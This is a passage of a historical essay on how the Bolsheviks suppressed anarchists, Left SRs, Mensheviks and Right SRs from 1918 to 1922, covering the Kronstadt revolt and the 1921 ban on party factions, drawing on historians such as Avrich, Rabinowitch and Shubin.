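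The Bolsheviks made their first pact with Makhno in March 1919, against the White general Anton Denikin. Two months later Makhno's men caught and executed two Cheka agents who had come to kill him, and in June Trotsky outlawed him. When Denikin advanced on Moscow that summer, the Bolsheviks and Makhno hastily renewed their alliance. In September Makhno broke through at the village of Peregonovka and cut Denikin's supply lines, which helped to save Moscow. At the end of the year, with Denikin in retreat, the Red command ordered Makhno to take his army to the Polish front. Avrich thinks the order was plainly meant to get him out of his home territory. Makhno refused, Trotsky outlawed him again, and the two sides fought for eight months.

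In October 1920 another White general, Pyotr Wrangel, attacked northwards from Crimea, and the Bolsheviks needed Makhno's help again. This time the government agreed to political terms. It would free all anarchists in Russian prisons and let anarchists publish and speak, as long as they did not call for the government's violent overthrow. Neither side saw the agreement as a sign of friendship. Ivan Charin, an eighteen-year-old in the Makhnovist delegation, defended the truce in the movement's newspaper as purely military and ruled out any recognition of the Soviet government.

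The pact lasted little more than a month. On 25 November, with Wrangel beaten, the Red Army seized Makhno's commanders in Crimea and shot them. The next day it attacked his headquarters at Gulyai-Polye, while the Cheka raided anarchist groups across the country. Ovsyannikov puts the number of people arrested at about 350, including Charin. The anarchists had planned a general congress in Kharkov for 1 December, so many of them were already in the city and easy to find.

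Makhno had ignored orders before, and a government that had just won a civil war was unlikely to leave an independent army in its grain country. Avrich thinks the Bolsheviks also feared that he would set off a wider peasant revolt. These were reasons to break up his army, but on the same night the government also withdrew its promise of political freedom to anarchists who commanded no troops. Makhno escaped to Romania the following year.

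In February 1921, 20,000 people marched in Moscow at the funeral of Peter Kropotkin, anarchism's most famous thinker. The naval revolt at Kronstadt began two weeks later, and the Cheka then closed the remaining anarchist bookshops, printing offices and clubs. It also arrested the Universalists, a Moscow circle of anarchists who supported the Soviet government, on charges of "banditry and underground activities". The group that replaced them promised the government unwavering support and said it would make its revolution "in interplanetary space but not upon Soviet territory".

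### The Left SRs in government

The Left SRs had bargained harder than the anarchists. Before joining the cabinet in December 1917, they obtained rules, dated 30 November (17 November), that made the Council of People's Commissars answerable to the Central Executive Committee. The Council had to submit every law and every important order to the committee, and each commissar had to report to it once a week. The Left SR leader Boris Kamkov called this an "immense victory". But the Left SRs had most wanted to restrain the Council's power to take emergency measures against enemies of the revolution, and the rules let it take those measures at once and explain itself afterwards.

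In office, the Left SRs achieved a good deal for the peasants. They ran the agriculture ministry, and the land law of 9 February (27 January) 1918 was largely their programme. It abolished private ownership of land and gave its use to those who worked it, with each family's share based on how many people it had to feed and how many of them could work. The Left SRs had much less success restraining the Bolsheviks. Isaac Steinberg, the commissar of justice whom the Bolsheviks had bypassed over the press tribunals, told his party in April that he had never held "real power".

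The party had also changed its position. It had defended the Constituent Assembly's right to meet but then went along with its closure. Prosh Proshian, a member of the party's pro-Bolshevik wing, had spoken for freedom of the press in the Central Executive Committee. Five months later, at the same April congress, he said that the people's power often had to use political terror, arrests and gags on the bourgeois press.

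The peace treaty ended the coalition. At the congress of soviets that ratified it in March, the Bolsheviks had about 65 per cent of the delegates and the Left SRs nearly 25 per cent, according to Cambridge University Library's *The Left Socialist Revolutionaries*. The Left SRs lost the vote and resigned from the cabinet. Many soon regretted it. Maria Spiridonova, their best-known leader, called abandoning the agriculture ministry in the middle of the land reform a "most grievous crime", and several provincial delegates agreed with her. The party kept its places in the soviets, on the boards of the ministries and in the Cheka, the political police, where it still had armed men.

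By the end of June the Left SRs had become much more confident. They were gaining support in the villages, where the government had begun to take grain by force, and they believed the German army was close to collapse. On 24 June their central committee decided that it was "possible and opportune" to organise attacks on leading representatives of German imperialism. Spiridonova now argued that even a German occupation of Moscow was nothing to fear, because it would rouse the peasants to revolt. A delegate named Roslavets was unconvinced, and told the party congress that if Kamkov had been running the government instead of Lenin, they would all be in Siberia.

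### The congress and the killing of Mirbach

The Fifth Congress of Soviets opened in Moscow's Bolshoi Theatre on 4 July 1918. The Left SRs had 352 of its 1,132 delegates, or 31 per cent. They had hoped for a majority that could lawfully cancel the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, and they suspected fraud.

They may have been right. *The Bolsheviks in Power* (Anarcho, 2008), a review of Rabinowitch's book of the same name, quotes his finding that the Left SRs on the credentials commission challenged the seats of roughly 399 Bolsheviks. Without those delegates, the Left SRs and their close allies, the SR Maximalists, would have outnumbered the Bolsheviks by about thirty. Some of the challenged seats may have been legitimate, so the true result could have been closer to a tie. But Rabinowitch thinks the Bolsheviks fabricated their large majority.

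On the first day Trotsky asked the congress to approve an order about fighting on the border with German-occupied Ukraine, where some Soviet units had attacked German troops without permission. Anyone who urged soldiers to disobey would go before a special tribunal, and foreign agents who called for an offensive and resisted arrest would be shot on the spot. In *How the Revolution Armed*, the record of his speeches (Trotsky, 1918), he tells opponents of the treaty that they are free to prepare for the next congress, but not to bring up the number of votes, and asks what the credentials commission has to do with the matter. If a third of the seats were in doubt, the commission's work was highly relevant. Trotsky was telling the Left SRs to win by voting while refusing to discuss whether the Bolsheviks had counted the delegates honestly.

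Two days later the Left SRs Yakov Blumkin and Nikolai Andreev entered the German embassy with forged papers and killed the ambassador, Count Wilhelm von Mirbach. Blumkin was a Cheka officer, and The Insider reports that another Left SR in the Cheka, Vyacheslav Aleksandrovich, supplied the official seals and the car. A Cheka detachment under the Left SR Dmitry Popov then took the telegraph office and arrested several Bolsheviks, including Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the Cheka, and Latsis, who later wrote the defence of the Cheka's founding. The American consul, Poole, estimated in *The Consul at Moscow (Poole) to the Secretary of State* that the Left SR force had no more than a thousand men. The Bolsheviks arrested all the party's delegates to the congress and had complete control of Moscow by noon the next day. In Petrograd they stormed the party's headquarters with field artillery, and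 Poole heard that the two sides together had about a hundred casualties.

### A bid for power or an attack on the peace

In Izvestiia's *Assassination of the German Ambassador* (1918), the Bolsheviks accused the Left SRs of trying to seize state power by force after losing the vote at the congress. Some later writers accept a version of this charge. Cambridge University Library's *6 July* states that the Left SRs expected the assassination to set off events that would remove the Bolsheviks from power. Popov's men did arrest the head of the political police and occupy the telegraph office, which are usual steps in a coup.

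Cinnella and Rabinowitch both reject this reading, because the decision of 24 June was to attack Germans. Cinnella cites the unpublished minutes of the Left SRs' last congress, in October 1918, where Vladimir Karelin reported that the central committee had approved the assassination with one vote against. Karelin said nobody had imagined that the Bolsheviks would go so far in defending German imperialism. The Left SRs apparently expected Germany to retaliate and the Bolsheviks to fight back alongside them. Cinnella also uses the minutes to argue against the émigré historian Yuri Felshtinsky, who suspected that the Bolsheviks were involved in the assassination.

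The course of the rising also fits an attack on the peace better than a planned coup. A party that meant to seize the state would hardly have left its whole congress delegation in a theatre where the government could lock the doors. In their proclamation that day, the Left SRs attacked the Bolsheviks as frightened servants of the Germans and called for the overthrow of German imperialism, but not for a new government. Even the Bolsheviks, in their own account in Izvestiia, began by charging that the Left SRs wanted to drag Russia into a war. Later in the same account, they expressed surprise at how little the Left SR leaders had understood what taking power would involve. The simplest explanation is that those leaders were not trying to take power.

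The distinction would have mattered less to a Bolshevik on 6 July. The Left SRs had used the government's own police to murder an ambassador and hold ministers' colleagues at gunpoint, and they were trying to force the country into a war the congress had refused. The danger was real, since by Serge's account the Allies had just landed at Murmansk, a Czech force held towns on the Volga, and manual workers in Petrograd were getting 200 grams of bread every two days. Any government would have put the rising down and tried those responsible.

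After the Left SR rising in Moscow, the Cheka shot Aleksandrovich and twelve of Popov's men, and the government imprisoned Spiridonova and other leaders. During July the Bolsheviks removed Left SRs from soviets all over Russia, dismissing those in the minority and, where Left SRs had a majority, breaking up the soviet by force and installing a more reliable one. Some deputies kept their seats by condemning the rising, sometimes in writing. Most local members had known nothing about the plan. At the party's October congress, the delegate from Vologda was still asking why the party had killed Mirbach, and the delegate from Vladimir reported that the Communists, as the Bolsheviks now called themselves, would tolerate the remaining Left SR officials for the moment and get rid of them later.

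## The Mensheviks and Right SRs: from election gains to prison and exile, 1918–1922

The Mensheviks and Right SRs walked out of the Second Congress of Soviets in November 1917, but they kept their places in many local soviets and began to win elections in the spring of 1918. Lenin had praised the soviets because workers could replace their delegates at any time. As food ran short and factories closed, workers in many towns wanted to replace their Bolshevik delegates.

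### The elections of spring 1918

The historian Vladimir Brovkin studied that spring's elections to the soviets of the provincial capitals and called the outcome the Mensheviks' political comeback. Rosenberg (1985) writes in *Russian Labor and Bolshevik Power after October* that Brovkin and the historian Roy Medvedev showed that the Mensheviks and SRs won popular majorities in every provincial capital that held an election.

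The winners of these elections rarely got to govern. *From the Power of the Soviets to the Power of the Party* (Shubin, 2019) describes several cases. In Yaroslavl, voters elected 47 Mensheviks, 13 SRs and 36 Bolsheviks. Red Guards broke up the new soviet's first meeting on 9 April. Workers went on strike and took weapons from the railway station but did not use them. The authorities arrested the Menshevik and SR leaders, but the court only censured them and banished the leading Menshevik from the province for a year. Before the next election, the Bolsheviks took seats away from the city's railway workers.

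At Sormovo, a factory district of Nizhny Novgorod, the Bolsheviks won 15 seats in the soviet and could count on one Left SR and one Maximalist, against seven Mensheviks and at least 13 SRs. The Bolsheviks walked out and set up their own bureau. Lenin and Yakov Sverdlov, the chairman of the Central Executive Committee, sent an envoy, and a meeting of pro-government deputies then decided that power belonged to the part of the soviet that supported soviet power. The majority could still discuss trade-union, economic and cultural questions. "Soviet power" had meant rule by whoever the soviets elected in 1917, but in Sormovo it now meant rule by the government's supporters, even though they had just lost the election.

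In Kostroma, too, the Mensheviks and SRs won in late April, and the Bolsheviks refused to hand power to "counter-revolution". After a violent demonstration in May, the Bolshevik and Left SR deputies decided that the soviet could work without the majority's deputies. In Kaluga the provincial government ordered that anyone who spoke against it should lose the right to hold office. In serious cases speakers were to be arrested on the spot, even if they were delegates speaking at an authorised meeting.

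The Bolsheviks could fairly say that the opposition parties were using the soviets to abolish them. The Kostroma demonstrators had marched under the slogan "Down with Soviet power and the grain monopoly!", and when the opposition won in Zlatoust, in the Urals, it restored the old town council and the soviet gave up its powers. But opinion had changed, and Lenin himself had argued that soviets were supposed to keep up with such changes.

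Brovkin's finding is easy to overstate. Shubin names eight more towns that the Bolsheviks lost, including Rostov, Ufa and Izhevsk, but says that all these places, though some were important, did not predominate.

Rosenberg objects on different grounds, arguing that hunger and unemployment drove that spring's protests more than politics did, and that many people who voted for the Mensheviks, and especially for the Left SRs, really wanted "better" Bolsheviks. Much of his evidence comes from the Conference of Factory Representatives, an assembly that right-wing Mensheviks had helped to found in Petrograd. The 28 participating factories for which he has figures had lost an average of half their jobs since January 1917, compared with about a fifth at 36 large factories that did not take part.

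Rosenberg's own count of protests doesn't fit this argument well. He found more than seventy strikes, demonstrations and hostile meetings in Petrograd between 9 May, when guards shot at hungry workers in nearby Kolpino, and the beginning of July. About forty were against shootings, arrests and other repression, and very few directly concerned wages or unemployment. Losing a job may explain who protested, but not what they were protesting about. The argument also does little to show that the Bolsheviks were safe at the polls, since votes cast out of hunger still count. It better explains why the opposition could not defend its gains. When the Conference called a general strike for 2 July, the government made any sign of sympathy a crime and set up machine guns at railway junctions, and by evening the strike had failed.

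In *Party Composition of Regional Authorities in the First Year of the Soviet Era*, Kontsevoy (2023) worked out the membership of 26 provincial congresses of soviets in European Russia, nearly all held from March to July 1918, and of the executive committees running 37 provinces by early July.

| | Delegates to congresses | Members of executive committees |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsheviks | 47.3% | 61.0% |
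| Left SRs | 27.8% | 32.9% |
| No party | 22.2% | 4.1% |
| All other socialists, including Mensheviks and Right SRs | 2.8% | 2.0% |

On these figures, the Mensheviks and Right SRs had almost no presence in provincial government. This contradicts Brovkin less than it seems to, because he looked at city elections, whereas the provincial congresses also represented soldiers and a very large rural population. Kontsevoy adds that peasants who used to elect SRs could now send their candidates as non-party delegates. The figures also reflect Bolshevik interference. In the 15 provinces with comparable data, the share of executive committee seats held by socialists outside the Bolshevik–Left SR alliance fell from 7.1 to 1.4 per cent between March and July, while they were winning in the cities. The Bolsheviks changed the election rules in Yaroslavl province to favour the towns, and did something similar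 in Nizhny Novgorod. In both provinces this helped the Bolsheviks mainly against the Left SRs.

The Mensheviks and Right SRs were winning soviet elections in industrial towns, among the people in whose name the Bolsheviks claimed to govern. Even so, the two parties were probably not about to take over the country through the soviets.

### The expulsion of 14 June 1918

The Bolsheviks passed the expulsion decree in the All-Russian Central Executive Committee of Soviets against the votes of the Left SRs. The committee first justified the decree as a response to an emergency. It said the government was going through its most difficult period, under attack from foreign imperialists and their allies at home, who used every means "from the most shameless calumny to conspiracy and armed uprisings". It then declared it intolerable for the soviets to contain parties that were trying to "discredit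 and overthrow" the government. Both phrases group criticism with rebellion. Every opposition party tries to discredit the government, so a Menshevik who had only criticised food policy had already done one of the two things the decree condemned.

The committee also charged both parties with organising armed attacks on workers and peasants. Their alleged partners were Kaledin and Kornilov on the Don, several White commanders in the Urals and Siberia, and most recently the Czechoslovak Legion, a force of former prisoners of war and volunteers that had revolted in May while crossing Russia. The committee referred to published documents but named no Menshevik or SR who had fought beside any of them. Because it accused the parties as a whole, members could not clear themselves by proving that they had taken no part in the attacks.

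The committee expelled both parties and urged every local soviet to do the same. It did not ban either party or order any arrests. Unlike the press decree, which had a weak sunset clause, this decree set no end date and no condition for the parties' return.

Martov thought the instruction to local soviets merely extended what was already happening. In a letter two days later he wrote that in nearly every place where the opposition had gained ground, armed men had dispersed the soviet or the Bolsheviks had expelled the opposition as counter-revolutionary. The decree gave local Bolsheviks the national legislature's approval for this. Some Bolsheviks disliked the decree. Pyotr Smidovich, one of the party's leaders in Moscow, told a party conference on 22 June that free re-election had always been the special feature of the soviets, and asked what was special about them without it. He predicted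 that the Mensheviks and SRs would come back as non-party delegates.

Shubin found that the Bolsheviks had been preparing the decree expelling the two parties since the first days of June, before the SRs set up a rival government at Samara on 8 June. At that point nobody knew what part the SR party, let alone the Mensheviks, was playing in the Czechoslovak revolt. He concludes that the civil war itself, not anything the two parties had done, led to the expulsion. That may be too generous to the SRs, who had come out for armed struggle at a conference in Moscow in May.

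The Bolsheviks did not enforce the decree everywhere at once. Petrograd held an election on 18–20 June in which Mensheviks and SRs could campaign and stand. Factories that were still working elected 262 deputies, of whom 127 were Bolsheviks, 46 SRs, 32 Left SRs, 29 Mensheviks and 28 members of no party. The Bolsheviks thus remained the most popular party among the city's workers, with 48.5 per cent of these seats on the official count. But they had also reserved seats for bodies they already controlled. The trade unions chose 144 deputies, each district soviet had three, and the committees of large factories that had closed could send one each. The opposition complained that the Bolsheviks were giving votes to "dead souls", and that a Bolshevik official had 500 times the voting power of a worker. After the election, the Bolsheviks stopped tolerating their opponents in Petrograd, who from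 July operated in the factories more or less underground.

### Which party had taken up arms

The charge of armed revolt was largely true of the Right SRs. Their Samara government, which called itself the Committee of Members of the Constituent Assembly, relied on Czechoslovak troops and declared war on both the Bolsheviks and Germany. The SRs could argue that their revolt defended an elected parliament against the people who had closed it. The decree also linked them to the White generals, with less justification. In November 1918 one of the men it named, Admiral Alexander Kolchak, overthrew the anti-Bolshevik government in the east and had its SR members arrested and deported.

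The Mensheviks are a harder case. Kasarov's *The Mensheviks under Foreign Intervention and Civil War in Russia* (2021) is useful because he has little sympathy for the party. He finds that its Central Committee was not preparing a revolt but that many local members joined one. In Yaroslavl, where the Bolsheviks had broken up the soviet in April, the head of the local Menshevik organisation helped plan the July 1918 rising and then joined the rebel administration. In Samara, Ivan Maisky, a Central Committee member, became the SR government's minister of labour. A Moscow group known as the "activists" wanted the whole party to join the fight.

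Martov and his colleagues opposed all this. They ruled that the activists were outside the party, told members to stay out of the civil war and out of anti-Bolshevik governments, and expelled Maisky and others. They had poor control over the party, and the Samara organisation ignored them. Martov later told his fellow Menshevik Pavel Axelrod that he and his colleagues had opposed a rising only because it was inexpedient, and that their resolution against one had preserved the people's right to revolt. Kasarov thinks they might have organised a revolt if they had been sure of winning.

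The Yaroslavl rising and Maisky's work in Samara, which a Bolshevik could cite as proof that the decree was right about the Mensheviks, both came after the decree was in preparation. Shubin thinks the treatment of the Yaroslavl soviet affected the workers' mood before the rising. People who had won an election and then lost the seats had less reason to listen to Martov. The Bolsheviks were also punishing the Menshevik leaders for the actions of members while preventing the leaders from disciplining them. Martov complained that Bolshevik terror made it impossible to hold a party congress that could judge the "mutinous elements".

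Local soviets mostly did as the committee had urged. The Petrograd soviet removed 34 Mensheviks during June and July, and the Moscow soviet expelled both parties on 25 July.

### Legal again, under supervision

By the autumn of 1918 the Mensheviks were moving towards the Bolsheviks, partly because of how the White generals had treated socialists. The Whites closed Menshevik papers in Kharkov and Sevastopol, and in Arkhangelsk the British had to step in to save arrested socialists from execution. Revolution in Germany also made socialism seem much closer. In October the Menshevik Central Committee resolved that the Bolshevik seizure of power had been "historically necessary".

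Lenin responded quickly. On 27 November he told party workers in Moscow that terror against the lower middle class had been right while that class opposed the Bolsheviks but would now be plain stupidity. He regarded the Mensheviks and SRs as that class's parties. Three days later the Central Executive Committee readmitted the Mensheviks to the soviets, saying that their leaders had given up their alliance with the bourgeoisie. It excluded any Menshevik groups still allied with Russian or foreign capitalists. In February 1919 the government granted the SRs an amnesty.

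This let the Mensheviks operate more freely for a while. At the end of December 1918 they held a national meeting in Moscow with delegates from 34 organisations, some of whom attacked the leadership for giving in. But the committee had returned the party's rights because it approved of the party's new position. The Bolsheviks would also decide which Mensheviks were still allied with capitalists, so any who changed their minds, or seemed to, could lose those rights again.

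The readmission did not restore competitive elections either. By the end of 1918, according to Shubin, the Bolsheviks were in effect appointing the members of many local soviets, and in 1919 and 1920 they let Mensheviks in only under strict control. In one rural district of Novgorod province, villagers complained that when they demanded an overdue election, the chairman of their soviet came out with a revolver, swore he would die before giving up his post, and fired at them.

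A party in this position is legal but can do very little. The few opposition papers that reopened in early 1919 did not last. Seats in the soviets gave the opposition little influence by themselves. In 1918, an opposition socialist deputy in Petrograd explained that the Bolsheviks would not let his group speak in the soviet and tolerated it only because large factories had elected it. The trade unions were the best refuge left, but the opposition could do less and less there too. The University of Warwick's *The 'Red Terror' and political opposition*, a guide to documents of the period, lists a British report of April 1920 in which exiled Russian trade unionists describe the removal of non-Communists from the unions and the arrest of critics.

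Each of these losses made the others worse. The Mensheviks could not easily tell voters that the Cheka had arrested their candidate if they had no newspaper, and they had no public place to protest a newspaper's closure once they had lost their deputies. Arrests removed the people who might have started new newspapers or stood for election. Leaving the parties legal also let the Bolsheviks point to the few Mensheviks at national congresses as proof that they tolerated other socialists, and adjust the pressure as the war required without having to defend a new law.

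The Cheka began hunting for members of the SR Central Committee in late 1919, less than a year after the amnesty, and caught several of them that winter. Chernov left the country in 1920. In October of that year the party ruled out armed resistance for the near future, and it later dismissed the large peasant revolt in Tambov province as a "semi-banditry movement", but the arrests continued.

### The arrests of 1921

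In early 1921, amid strikes in Petrograd and the naval revolt at Kronstadt, the government arrested the leading Mensheviks and SRs who were still free. By the middle of the year it held every member of the SR Central Committee who had not emigrated, along with many of the people the party had chosen to replace them. Martov had gone to Germany the previous autumn. The government imprisoned Fyodor Dan, the other main Menshevik leader, for nearly a year and sent him abroad in 1922.

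The government issued no decree to explain the arrests, and one would have been hard to justify. The charge of armed revolt had never fitted the Menshevik leaders and no longer fitted the SR leaders. The Mensheviks were apparently still formally allowed in the soviets, to which they had been readmitted in November 1918. By arresting people one at a time, the Cheka could remove both parties' members without anyone having to argue that the parties were illegal.

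By the time of the arrests the main White armies had lost, so the civil war no longer required them, although the unrest was serious. That spring the government also gave up taking grain by force and allowed peasants to sell their surplus. The Mensheviks and SRs had been calling for freer trade since 1918. Adopting part of their programme while imprisoning them probably made them more dangerous to the government, because workers might ask why the parties that had been right about trade were not in office. Siegelbaum writes that the two parties afterwards led "a ghostly existence", and that the government used them as an excuse for unrest among the workers and doubts among the Bolsheviks.

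### The trial of the SRs

On 28 December 1921 the Bolshevik Central Committee secretly decided to put the SR leaders on public trial and asked Stalin, Dzerzhinsky and Kamenev to choose when to announce it. Kamenev had resigned from the committee four years earlier because it would not share power with the other socialist parties. In February 1922 Lenin wrote to the commissar of justice calling for quicker repression of the Mensheviks and SRs and for "model trials" in the big cities. He wanted the courts and the press to explain the meaning of these trials to the public.

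The announcement came while the Communist International, Moscow's federation of Communist parties, was trying to arrange joint action with the two federations of non-Communist socialists. Both federations protested. At a conference in Berlin in April 1922, the Bolshevik negotiator, Karl Radek, promised that the trial would be public, the accused could choose their lawyers, and there would be no death sentences. Lenin complained in print that the Bolsheviks had conceded too much, but said they should keep the agreement.

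The Bolsheviks kept little of what they had promised. The trial opened in Moscow on 8 June before three judges, all Communists, and the authorities gave most of the audience seats to party supporters. The twelve main defendants were charged under a criminal code that had come into force a week earlier, for acts committed years before. They argued that the 1919 amnesty covered them, but the court rejected this. Four foreign socialists who had come to defend them withdrew within days, and the government let them leave the country only after they went on hunger strike.

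On 20 June the presiding judge, Georgy Pyatakov, joined a demonstration of at least 150,000 people, many carrying banners calling for death sentences. He promised the crowd a severe verdict. That evening he allowed delegations of workers into court to denounce the defendants for two and a half hours. The Russian defence lawyers protested and resigned, and the authorities reportedly arrested three of them. The prosecution called 58 witnesses, and the court heard nine of the forty the defence wanted.

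The case had some basis in fact. In a statement about the trial, the SRs abroad wrote of their party's "state of war" with both the Bolsheviks and the Whites. There was much weaker evidence that the party's leaders had ordered the murder of the Petrograd Bolshevik V. Volodarsky in June 1918 and the shooting of Lenin that August. This accusation rested largely on two former SRs, one of whom had joined the Bolsheviks in 1919.

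The court sentenced all twelve to death. The Bolshevik leadership confirmed the sentences but suspended them, to be carried out only if the SRs continued armed struggle. Foreign pressure was probably a large part of the reason for the suspension, since the Bolsheviks had made a public promise to parties whose cooperation they wanted. Suspension also suited the Bolsheviks because it made the prisoners hostages for the behaviour of what remained of their party. The authorities later commuted the sentences, but the protests did not restore the SRs' newspapers, seats or freedom.

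Karl Kautsky, a leading Marxist theorist outside Russia, wrote that the SRs' real crime was that they were winning the trust of working people. He must have had little evidence for this by 1922, when the party's leaders were in prison and its press was gone, but it fairly describes what had worried the Bolsheviks in the spring of 1918. The arrests continued after the trial. In 1927 Dan forwarded a statement to the British Trades Union Congress, also on the University of Warwick list, about the Mensheviks whom the Soviet police were still arresting.

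## The 1921 ban on factions and the dispute over the emergency

By the winter of 1920–1921 the Bolsheviks no longer faced a large enemy army. Avrich's *Kronstadt 1921* dates the armistice with Poland to 12 October 1920, and in mid-November Wrangel, the last of the leading White generals in European Russia, shipped his army out of Crimea. People who had put up with censorship and one-party rule because of the war now had good reason to expect an end to both. The anarchist Ida Mett wrote in *The Kronstadt Uprising of 1921* that the workers who had made the October Revolution had reluctantly given up their demands for equality and real freedom while the fighting lasted. The Kronstadt revolt began three months after the fighting stopped.

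### The strikes and the Kronstadt revolt

Petrograd was short of fuel and food that winter. In January the government cut the bread ration in the big cities by a third, and in late February workers at several large factories went on strike. Zinoviev, who now ran the city, declared martial law. He locked strikers out of their factories, so they lost their rations, and the Cheka arrested strike leaders and Mensheviks. He also brought in emergency food and removed the roadblocks where armed squads confiscated what townspeople had bought in the villages. By the first days of March the strikes were dying down.

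The sailors at Kronstadt, an island naval base about twenty miles west of the city, had sent a delegation to find out what was happening. On 28 February, after hearing its report, they adopted fifteen demands at a meeting on the battleship Petropavlovsk. The *Demands of the Kronstadt Insurgents* (1921) stated that the existing soviets "do not represent the will of the workers and peasants". It called for immediate new elections by secret ballot, with freedom to campaign, and for freedom of speech and the press for workers, peasants, anarchists and the left-wing socialist parties. It also called for the release of socialist prisoners, equal rations, and the right of peasants who hired no labour to farm as they liked. Stepan Petrichenko, the naval clerk who chaired the meeting, signed a record of a unanimous vote with two abstentions.

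The Kronstadt sailors' main demand was the right to replace soviet delegates, which Lenin himself had cited in arguing against the Constituent Assembly. They did not ask for the Assembly to be restored or for any freedom for the Kadets. But the Bolsheviks would probably have lost their majority in many soviets if free elections had been held in March 1921, so they could not grant even this limited demand without risking their hold on the government.

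On 2 March the sailors formed a Provisional Revolutionary Committee under Petrichenko and arrested several Bolshevik officials. In the first issue of their newspaper, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, the committee asked everyone to stay at work while it arranged "proper and fair elections to a new Soviet". The government announced that a former tsarist general, Alexander Kozlovsky, was behind the revolt. Kozlovsky was in the fortress as an artillery specialist employed by the Bolsheviks, but he did not lead the sailors. Years later Trotsky claimed instead that the revolutionary sailors of 1917 had left for the front and raw peasant recruits had replaced them. The historian Israel Getzler checked the surviving service records for the two battleships that led the revolt and found that more than nine in ten of the men had joined the navy before 1918.

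The government made little effort to negotiate. On 5 March, Alexander Berkman and Emma Goldman, anarchists then in Petrograd, offered to help mediate and got no answer. Trotsky demanded unconditional surrender. He had a strong practical reason to hurry, because the ice around the island would melt within weeks. After that, infantry could not have reached the fortress, and foreign ships could have supplied it.

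A first assault across the ice failed on 8 March. The second began on the night of 16–17 March, with about 50,000 troops and some 300 delegates who had left the Bolsheviks' Tenth Party Congress to join them. The Kronstadt fortress fell on 18 March. About 8,000 people escaped over the ice to Finland. In the following months tribunals sentenced more than 2,000 prisoners to death. On the day Kronstadt fell, the government signed its final peace with Poland at Riga. Berkman, in *The Kronstadt Rebellion*, complained that the Bolsheviks would compromise with foreign capitalists but not with their own people.

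Avrich sympathized strongly with the Kronstadt sailors but still thought the Bolsheviks were justified in suppressing their revolt. One can accept that judgment, given the approaching thaw and the hostile states across the gulf, and still question why the party restricted its own members in the same week.

### The resolution on party unity

The Tenth Congress met in Moscow from 8 to 16 March. The party had spent the winter arguing about the trade unions, and two opposition groups within it had been active since before that argument. The Workers' Opposition, led by the metalworker Alexander Shlyapnikov, wanted an elected congress of producers to run the economy. The Democratic Centralists wanted more power for the party's elected local bodies. Neither group proposed to let the other socialist parties back into politics.

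The opposition groups were also weak. In the congress vote on the trade unions, Lenin's side won 336 votes, Trotsky's 50 and the Workers' Opposition 18. The leadership had treated these groups fairly tolerantly until then, and Lenin reminded the delegates that the party's central newspaper had printed 250,000 copies of the Workers' Opposition platform.

On its last day the congress adopted *On Party Unity* (1921). It defined factions as groups with their own platforms that tried to create their own discipline, and ordered them all to dissolve at once, with immediate expulsion from the party for disobeying. Members could still criticise the party's failings. The delegates called such criticism unquestionably necessary and promised to publish discussion pamphlets for it. But critics had to put any proposal before the whole party without first working it out in a group that shared a platform,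 and had to remember that enemies surrounded the party.

Under the ban, a member could voice disagreement with the leaders but could not organise with others who shared it. The leaders met constantly, agreed on a common line and controlled appointments, so they could do what the resolution forbade their critics to do. A delegate named Rafail proposed adding that members should discuss disputed questions at general meetings and in the press. The congress rejected the amendment, according to the editorial notes on Lenin's speeches.

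The congress cited Kronstadt as its main evidence that factions were dangerous. It argued that the Whites had given up on open counter-revolution and would now adopt soviet slogans, pose as communists and even take positions to the left of communism. This charge was much broader than the one the Bolsheviks had made in 1918, when they accused the Mensheviks of working with particular White generals. People could at least look for evidence of contact between a Menshevik and a general. Under the new reasoning, a critic who sounded like a sincere communist might be an enemy in disguise, and nothing the critic said could prove otherwise.

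In *Preliminary Draft Resolution of the Tenth Congress of the R.C.P* and the speeches printed with it, Lenin gave reasons for the ban beyond Kronstadt. Famine and exhaustion had turned much of the population against the government. Disagreements inside the party had come close to a split, which he said had not happened at any earlier congress. The party was also about to stop seizing grain, a sharp change in policy, and he wanted no separate groups when it did so. He told the delegates that the internal situation was in some respects a greater danger than Denikin and Yudenich, the White generals who had threatened Moscow and Petrograd in 1919.

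Lenin does not seem to have wanted to end all argument in the party for good. When David Ryazanov, a Marxist scholar, moved to forbid the election of congress delegates by platform, Lenin opposed the motion and asked what the party would do if it faced another question like the Brest-Litovsk peace. He said that one congress could not bind the elections to the next, and that members had to be able to appeal to the whole party on a fundamental issue. It is hard to see how anyone could have run on a platform after the party had expelled people for forming groups around one, but the exchange suggests that Lenin expected the ban to be looser than it became.

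The delegates wrote no end date or condition for lifting the ban into the resolution, whereas the press decree had included a promise of repeal.

### The secret clause and its use

The congress kept Point 7 of Lenin's draft secret. Under the party's rules, only a congress could elect members of the Central Committee, but Point 7 made an exception that allowed the leadership to expel them. This required a joint meeting of the committee's full members, its alternate members and the Control Commission, which handled party discipline, for a total of 47 people. If two-thirds agreed that a Central Committee member had broken discipline or tolerated a faction, they could demote him to alternate member or, "as an extreme measure", expel him from the party.

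A Democratic Centralist objected that the clause was superfluous because the committee already had this power. Lenin correctly answered that it did not. He said that "no democracy or centralism would ever tolerate" a committee with the right to expel members whom a congress had elected, and that the party was adopting the measure only because the situation was so dangerous. He hoped never to use it. Another delegate, Kiselyov, spoke against the clause, but the congress adopted it.

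The leadership tried to use the ban less than five months later, against Shlyapnikov. Lenin had insisted on bringing him into the Central Committee as a sign of comradely confidence, but he had kept criticising the committee's economic policy outside its meetings. On 9 August 1921 a joint meeting voted on expelling him, and the motion fell one vote short of two-thirds, according to the party resolution *On Certain Members of the Former Workers' Opposition*. The meeting then warned him that any further criticism of the committee's policy outside the committee was "absolutely inadmissible". The Whites had no part in the dispute, and the Kronstadt revolt had been over for almost five months.

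In January 1924, a few days before Lenin died, a party conference condemned Trotsky and his supporters as a faction and decided to publish the clause. *Resolutions and Decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* lists the later steps in its contents. A joint meeting in July 1926 dealt with Mikhail Lashevich, an ally of Zinoviev, and another in October 1927 expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev from the Central Committee. The party expelled both men altogether in November, and Kamenev in December.

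Trotsky had supported the ban in 1921, and Zinoviev had spent that February breaking strikes. This put them in a weak position to argue against the rule, so they mostly denied being a faction. Russia was at peace in 1927, although Britain had broken off relations that May and the leadership talked constantly about the danger of war.

### Explanations of the suppression

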